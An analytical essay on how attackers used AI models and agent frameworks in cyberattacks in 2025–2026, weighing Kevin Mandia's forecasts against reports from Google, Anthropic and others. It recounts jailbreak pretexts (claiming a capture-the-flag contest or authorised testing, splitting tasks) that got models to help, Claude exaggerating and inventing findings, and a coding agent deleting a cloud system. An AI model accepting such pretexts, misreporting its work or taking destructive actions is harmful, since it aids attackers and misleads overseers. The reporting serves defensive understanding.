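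PROMPTSTEAL is the more important of the two. APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used it against Ukraine, and GTIG called it the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. The model wrote commands for collecting system information and copying documents, which a competent programmer could have included in the malware. APT28 probably used a model because it leaves fewer fixed instructions for security software to look for.

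It also helps explain why GTIG had seen so few Russians using Gemini in January. At least one Russian group was using AI outside Gemini, as GTIG had suspected. The malware used Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and reached it through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models. GTIG could not have found this by reading Gemini prompts.

### Better excuses

Attackers had also become better at disguising their requests to Gemini. One attacker with links to China had broken into a system and asked Gemini for weaknesses in it, but Gemini refused. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, a legitimate hacking contest, and Gemini gave it information it could use. The attacker went on to begin many of its prompts with the same claim. An Iranian group posed as students finishing a university project.

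These are social engineering tricks aimed at a model, and the first one worked. The failed jailbreaks in the January report therefore poorly predicted how well the safeguards would hold up, perhaps because those attackers had made little effort. Google says it has since strengthened the model and the classifiers that screen requests.

While using Gemini, the Iranian group pasted in a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. A careful attacker would not make that mistake, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the reports.

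According to the same report, North Korean cryptocurrency thieves used Gemini to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. They also sent victims deepfake images and video of people in the cryptocurrency industry, though GTIG did not trace those to Gemini. APT42 tried to build a tool for querying databases of personal information, for example to find a phone number's owner or track someone's travel. Mandiant had warned in 2023 that intelligence services might use machine learning on stolen data in roughly this way.

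### February and May 2026: from prompts to attacks

Most of the 2025 findings were limited to prompts, which show what an attacker wanted to know. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February and covering the last quarter of 2025, also linked some prompts to attacks.

The clearest case involved an unattributed attacker that GTIG calls UNC6418. It used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards GTIG saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group used Gemini to research people in Pakistan and soon added similar targets there to its campaign, but GTIG saw no direct link between the research and the targeting. The report does not establish that either attacker would have failed without AI.

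APT42 was now giving Gemini a target's biography and asking for a persona or story that would get a reply. GTIG warned of attackers using models to keep up believable conversations until the victim trusts the sender. Filters may have trouble catching these conversations because the first few messages don't have to contain anything malicious.

GTIG still saw no breakthrough capabilities. It reported another experimental program, HONESTCUE, which used Gemini to generate code for fetching more malware. GTIG thought one person or a small group had made it. It also found that attackers were increasingly interested in AI agents, and it found an advertisement for a tool that would supposedly create them, but it had no evidence of such tools in real attacks.

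In May 2026 GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit it had identified that it believed was developed with AI. An attacker planned to use the exploit in a wide-scale attack. Google was fairly confident about AI's role but less sure that it had stopped the attack, saying that finding the exploit early "may have prevented that from happening".

Google also described groups linked to China and North Korea using AI to search for and exploit flaws. Some told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, and some used specialised collections of security data. In its January 2025 report, by contrast, Google said attackers had mainly researched flaws that were already public.

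### September to November 2026: AI agents in real intrusions

The September report drew on Mandiant's investigations, detections on Google's platforms and the tracking of known groups, according to CyberInsider. Its main case came from a break-in that Mandiant investigated, which is stronger evidence than a prompt.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a case from the second quarter of 2026. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to create a group of agents there. The agents scanned for credentials and collected thousands, handling errors without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. The operation took less than six hours.

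It is less clear whether a person or the agents broke in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the agents also compromised the cloud system. SiliconANGLE says they were used after the break-in, which would mean a person broke in and the agents carried out the theft. That seems likelier, because the agents were working from inside the victim's systems.

Google had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. But Hultquist, who in 2023 had complained of speculation about attackers and AI, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He was right to call this an assumption, since nobody can check every threat actor.

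On 30 October, Google and Mandiant followed up with *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against agentic attack frameworks. These are software packages in which several AI agents share the work of an intrusion. The guide reported that attackers had recently used such frameworks in highly automated break-ins.

ARTEX was built for authorised testing by red teams. Marchive (2026), in *Test d’intrusion*, describes it as open software that became public in July and is far from the only tool of its kind. Cisco Talos (2026), in *ARTEX and beyond*, is concerned that these frameworks can chain reconnaissance, tests for flaws and later steps, allowing less skilled attackers to do more and work faster.

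In 2024, Mandia called it almost impossible to spot attackers' use of AI. Frameworks may also make this easier, because the agents act on the victim's network. Amazon executives quoted in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that attackers using these tools can blend in, but that the tools leave recognisable traces. If they do, investigators should be able to count at least some of these cases.

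Google used its strongest language on 16 November. In the subtitle of that day's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it described agentic activity as crossing "a significant threshold", and it titled the accompanying post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, Google had reported no fully autonomous attack.

The two positions may be compatible. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that a framework turned flaws into working attacks by itself. That is a serious advance on collecting passwords, but it is one stage of an intrusion, and "autonomous" can describe one stage or the whole intrusion. The Google post also promotes a Gemini-based defence product, so its title deserves less weight than the incidents.

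### Mandiant's own cases

*M-Trends 2026* is a useful check on these reports because it starts from successful break-ins rather than AI use. It attributed the vast majority of 2025's break-ins to human and systemic failures.

This is consistent with GTIG's findings. An attacker can research a target with Gemini, write to them in good English and still get in only because someone reset a password for a stranger. But it limits what one can conclude from the prompts, because attackers' widespread use of AI had not changed the main reasons they succeeded by the end of 2025. The credential theft and the ARTEX intrusions came later, so *M-Trends 2026* does not cover them.

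### How the records compare with Mandia's themes

GTIG's findings support some of the concerns associated with Mandia and can't settle others:

| Theme | What Google recorded | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering in writing | Lures, translations and invented personas, with one set of searches followed by phishing | Supported |
| Cloned voices on help-desk calls | A clone made with another company's tool leaves no Gemini prompts | Outside what Google can see from Gemini |
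| Reconnaissance | Research on people, companies and armed forces in every report of 2025 and in February 2026 | Supported |
| False identities on paper | Cover letters, job research and an apparently altered photo | Supported |
| Deepfaked job interviews | The call takes place on the employer's chosen software, with a face-changing tool from elsewhere | Outside what Google can see from Gemini |
| AI behind the zero-days of 2023 | Mostly research on flaws that were already public | Unsupported |
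| AI behind zero-day exploits in 2026 | One exploit that Google believes someone developed with AI | Supported by one case |

Google's records of Gemini use can neither confirm nor refute Mandia's two most specific forecasts, the fake voice and the "mask", because both are outside Google's view. Better evidence comes from companies that investigate the calls and the hires.

In May 2024, Mandia wondered whether AI was helping attackers find flaws faster. Google first attributed an exploit to AI two years later, though attackers could have developed earlier ones using a model that Google doesn't run. Google said AI had helped develop the exploit, which is a separate job from finding the flaw, so the case doesn't quite match what Mandia suggested.

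## From a forecast of AI-agent attacks to a warning of attacker advantage, 2025 to 2026

In spring 2025 Mandia made a forecast about AI agents that was specific enough to check. He spoke to a reporter on the sidelines of that year's RSA Conference, and Axios' *Mandiant founder warns of AI-powered cyberattacks* set out what he expected. It comes down to four claims:

1. Someone would use an AI agent to carry out a cyberattack within about a year.
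2. Criminals would do it before states.
3. They would use a less controlled model, not one from OpenAI, Anthropic or another well-known company.
4. People probably wouldn't recognise it as the work of AI.

The one-year figure is Axios's paraphrase, and Mandia's own words went further. He recalled a 2001 case in which the FBI arrested two Russian hackers who had written scripts to buy things on eBay with stolen credit cards. If criminals were automating purchases back then, he said, "trust me, there's already an AI agent doing this".

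He expected criminals to go first because he reasoned that they must be researching how to use AI, just as legitimate organisations were. He thought the first version of a new kind of attack is usually "a bit sloppy" and that China and other states would take their time. As for the model, he considered the big companies "pretty darn good" at blocking blatant misuse. He gave no separate reason for the fourth claim, but it follows from his remark to CRN in 2024 that AI is almost impossible to spot in an attack.

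Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Axios that criminals might already be capable of such an attack but had little need for it. He called them "really lazy" and said victims make stealing money so easy that nobody has to do anything fancy.

A remark by Mandia at the same conference supports Wisniewski. For years he had argued that basic security hygiene, such as prompt patching, did little against the best attackers. "Hygiene does matter, I finally got there", he told the audience, according to Digitpatrox. He had changed his mind because n-days, which are publicly known flaws, lay behind some of the most damaging breaches. An attacker who can get in through such flaws doesn't need an AI agent. But agents are well suited to checking thousands of systems for them, so the existence of easy targets is little reason to expect criminals not to use agents.

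### Two attacks with Claude

The first good test of the forecast came from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published in August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and helped decide which data to steal. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

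The second case was a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. A typical intrusion went like this:

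1. A human operator chose the target.
2. Claude mapped its systems, looked for a flaw and prepared a way to exploit it.
3. The operator reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude got in, collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service.
5. The operator approved what to take.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based partly on the pace of the requests, which reached several per second, too fast for a person.

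Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as new discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Scoring the forecast

| Claim | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-agent attack within a year | Right | Anthropic identified the criminal case in June 2025 and the Chinese one in September |
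| Criminals before states | Probably right | The criminal case surfaced about three months earlier |
| A less controlled model | Wrong in both cases | Both attackers used Claude |
| Probably not recognised as AI | Hard to test | Anthropic recognised both, but it could see the requests |

Mandia's first claim was, if anything, too cautious. The Chinese campaign came less than five months after he spoke, and it meets a stricter standard than the criminal's case, which one could discount because the criminal was still directing Claude closely, as Anthropic later pointed out.

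It is less certain whether criminals or states started first, because the dates show when Anthropic noticed each attacker, not when the attacker started. The August report also lists a Chinese attacker who used Claude for nearly every type of step in an intrusion. If that attacker worked for the state, criminals may have had no lead. The Chinese group also moved quickly.

Mandia got the third claim wrong, although he was right that the big companies' models refuse blatant requests. Both attackers disguised their requests by telling Claude that they were doing authorised security testing, and the Chinese group also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Google had found attackers using similar excuses on Gemini.

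However, Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about a later Anthropic study in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, and adds that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. So although Mandia was wrong about the best-documented early attacks, he could still be right about most of the others.

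The fourth claim is hard to test because investigators record an unrecognised AI attack as an ordinary one. The list of known AI attacks therefore contains only cases that count against Mandia. He said "probably", so two recognised cases don't refute him, especially when the company that recognised them runs the model. A fairer test would be to give breach investigators traces of ordinary attacks mixed with traces of attacks that a model company has already linked to its model, and count how many of the AI attacks they identify.

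### Mandia's warning in 2026

At the next RSA Conference, in March 2026, Mandia predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two" in a joint interview for CyberScoop's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be ‘insane’* (2026). He argued that the contest is already unequal because one attacker can create work for millions of defenders, and that speed makes it more unequal.

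Speed would favour attackers even if both sides had the same AI, probably because AI doesn't speed up everything a defender has to do. One person who finds a flaw in a popular product can use it straight away, whereas thousands of organisations must each test a fix, find a time to install it and hope that nothing breaks. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several technology companies who took part in the interview, gave the example of patches, which show skilled attackers where a flaw was. He expected AI agents to turn that clue into a working attack within a day. This would make n-days, which Mandia had worried about a year earlier, considerably more dangerous.

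Mandia also thought that agents already outperformed people in parts of an attack. They can pursue hundreds of lines of attack at once, and inside a network they can read technical manuals and recorded traffic faster than any person, which speeds up reconnaissance. He said they could also slow down to human speed to avoid detection. Doing so would give up some of the advantage he was warning about.

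Mandia thought the world was seeing "less than 50 percent" of governments' AI capability, because nobody wanted to be the first to "open that door". He had given a related reason for holding back in February, in Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026). He said a major attack would hit one industry or a few targets, such as utilities, because using the best weapons on everything would waste them.

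That reasoning is plausible, since defenders can study a weapon once someone has used it. But nobody outside those governments knows the total, so outsiders can't judge the 50% figure. A Chinese state group had used an AI agent against some 30 organisations six months earlier, which is somewhat at odds with Mandia's claim. He may have been thinking of sabotage, which is far more provocative than stealing data.

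In August he told the *Shawn Ryan Show* podcast that attackers would stay ahead for the next one to two years and that AI would favour defenders after that, according to the summary in Shortform's *#328 Kevin Mandia* (2026). He also expected AI to let small countries and criminal gangs attack at the level of the leading cyber powers. He had said "the next year or two" in March, so the expected end of the attackers' lead had slipped by about five months, a small change for such a loose forecast.

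### What the warnings rest on

Mandia's company Armadin launched publicly in March 2026 with $189.9 million from investors. It sells protection against the kind of attacks he had warned about, using AI agents that attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. SecurityWeek's *Kevin Mandia’s Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding* quotes his launch article, in which he predicted that "virtually all cyberattacks will be AI-based" within a few years and argued that defence must become autonomous. The investors included Ballistic Ventures, where he is a founder and general partner.

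His statements have three quite different kinds of support: attacks in the wild, Armadin's own tests, and his judgement about the present or future.

| What Mandia said | When | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws lay behind some of the most damaging breaches | Spring 2025 | Attacks in the wild |
| Agents can evade the security software on a company's computers in under an hour | March 2026 | Armadin's agents |
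| Every application tested at a Fortune 150 company had a serious weakness | March 2026 | Armadin's test |
| AI can do in five to ten minutes what takes a red team days | August 2026 | Probably Armadin's work |
| States show less than half of their AI capability | March 2026 | Judgement |
| Virtually all attacks will be AI-based within a few years | March 2026 | Forecast |
| Defenders will benefit more after one to two years | August 2026 | Forecast |

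Only the oldest statement in the table is based on real attacks, and it isn't about AI. Mandia could draw on Mandiant's investigations when he ran the company, but now he relies mostly on what his own AI agents can do. This change is easy to miss because he speaks with the same authority.

The Fortune 150 test is still good evidence that agents can find serious flaws, though it shows little about how often criminals use them to do so. In every application it tested, Armadin found either a way to run its own code or a way for data to leak out, even though the client had a strong security team. Such findings are fairly hard to exaggerate, because the client can check them. But Mandia didn't say how many applications were tested or compare the agents with a human red team working on the same ones, and good human testers also find serious flaws in large companies. The test also covered only one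 client, and he presumably picked a striking result to tell a reporter about.

He exaggerated further when discussing company directors, who ask after such tests how likely a real attack is: "With AI, it's 100 percent." If attacks become cheap enough, most large companies can certainly expect attempts, but not necessarily successful ones, and a test cannot establish that either is 100% likely.

### What others were seeing

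Evidence from other companies makes it harder to dismiss Mandia's warning as a sales pitch. In February 2026 Axios noted that Amazon's security researchers had found a Russian-speaking group using AI to plan and carry out successful attacks on more than 600 firewalls. It also cited CrowdStrike's finding that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to others. That was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. This fits Mandia's emphasis on speed, although it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

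In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored each account on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Over the year to March 2026, the share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

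Most of this was still preparation. Sixty-nine percent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network. The swarms of agents that Mandia describes were therefore rare among attackers using Claude, at least until March. The attack frameworks that worried Google in the autumn, including ARTEX, came later.

Anthropic published another report in September 2026, covering December 2025 to August 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals, which bears on Mandia's expectation that elite skills will spread. The cases included a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Anthropic had seen a less advanced example in 2025, when it found North Korean remote workers who seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without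 Claude.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the September cases as cheaper attacks rather than new ones. But apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of them involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, the best AI available.

In August, Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, took a position close to Mandia's. *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries* (Jones, 2026) reports its researchers' warning that attackers were already using AI to move faster than modern defences could handle. Palo Alto Networks had spent months in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, two programmes concerned with what the strongest models can do in cybersecurity. Some of its confidence may therefore come from testing models, as Mandia's does, rather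 than from watching attackers.

Hogg (2026) reported in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* that Greg Davison spent a weekend in November, about two weeks after Google's guide to the new attack frameworks, taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks. The incident-response firms he contacted had no capacity left. In March, Mandia had warned that companies would not "have time to call Mandiant on a Thursday afternoon". He meant that attacks would be too fast, but a shortage of responders has much the same effect.

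One weekend is limited evidence, but on 2 December Palo Alto Networks described a broader rise in demand for incident response. In *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, Jones (2026) attributes the rise to serious software flaws as well as agents. These causes are hard to separate because agents make the flaws easier to exploit.

All of these companies have commercial interests in the subject. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell defences, Anthropic promotes Claude as a defensive tool, and Google's parent company stands to gain from Mandia's success because Google Ventures invested in Armadin. Still, they compete with one another and work from different data, and Anthropic had to admit that attackers had misused its own product. Mandia also made his forecast about AI agents months before Armadin's first, quiet announcement in late 2025, though he was already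 investing in security startups. His commercial interest is a good reason to discount his round numbers, but a weaker reason to doubt that attackers were gaining in 2026.

Even if attackers have the advantage, a company may have better uses for its next dollar than AI-driven attack testing. Stamos wanted to rewrite old software in safer programming languages and make it harder for intruders to move around once inside. Mandia's lesson from 2025 was to patch known flaws, though that gets harder if attackers need only a day to exploit them. Testing can show a company what to fix first, but someone still has to fix it.

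Handing defence entirely to machines can also be risky. In Axios' *How to protect against a major AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, warned against removing people from the review of agents' decisions. Axios gave the example of an AI coding agent that took part of Amazon's cloud service offline for 13 hours after deciding to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. A defensive agent that cuts off anything suspicious could do similar damage without any attacker involved.

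### Did he change his mind?

In 2024 Mandia told CRN that AI would help defenders more than attackers, but in 2026 he said that attackers had the advantage. He was probably talking about different periods, since he still expects defenders to come out ahead eventually.

That is mostly right, but a little generous. Mandia put no date on his answer to CRN and didn't mention that things might get worse first, so a security chief who read the interview would not have prepared for two years of attacker advantage. He kept his long-term view but later added that the near term would be bad, which is a substantial revision, though not a reversal.

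Mandia's reasons for optimism changed more than his conclusion. In 2024 he cited defenders' access to their own data and AI's ability to make inexperienced analysts useful sooner. In February 2026 he told Axios that within five years AI agents built for attack would be training agents built for defence, "with not a lot of humans in either loop". By August he was also stressing the use of AI to find and fix flaws before software goes on sale, and had largely stopped citing its help for novice analysts reading log files.
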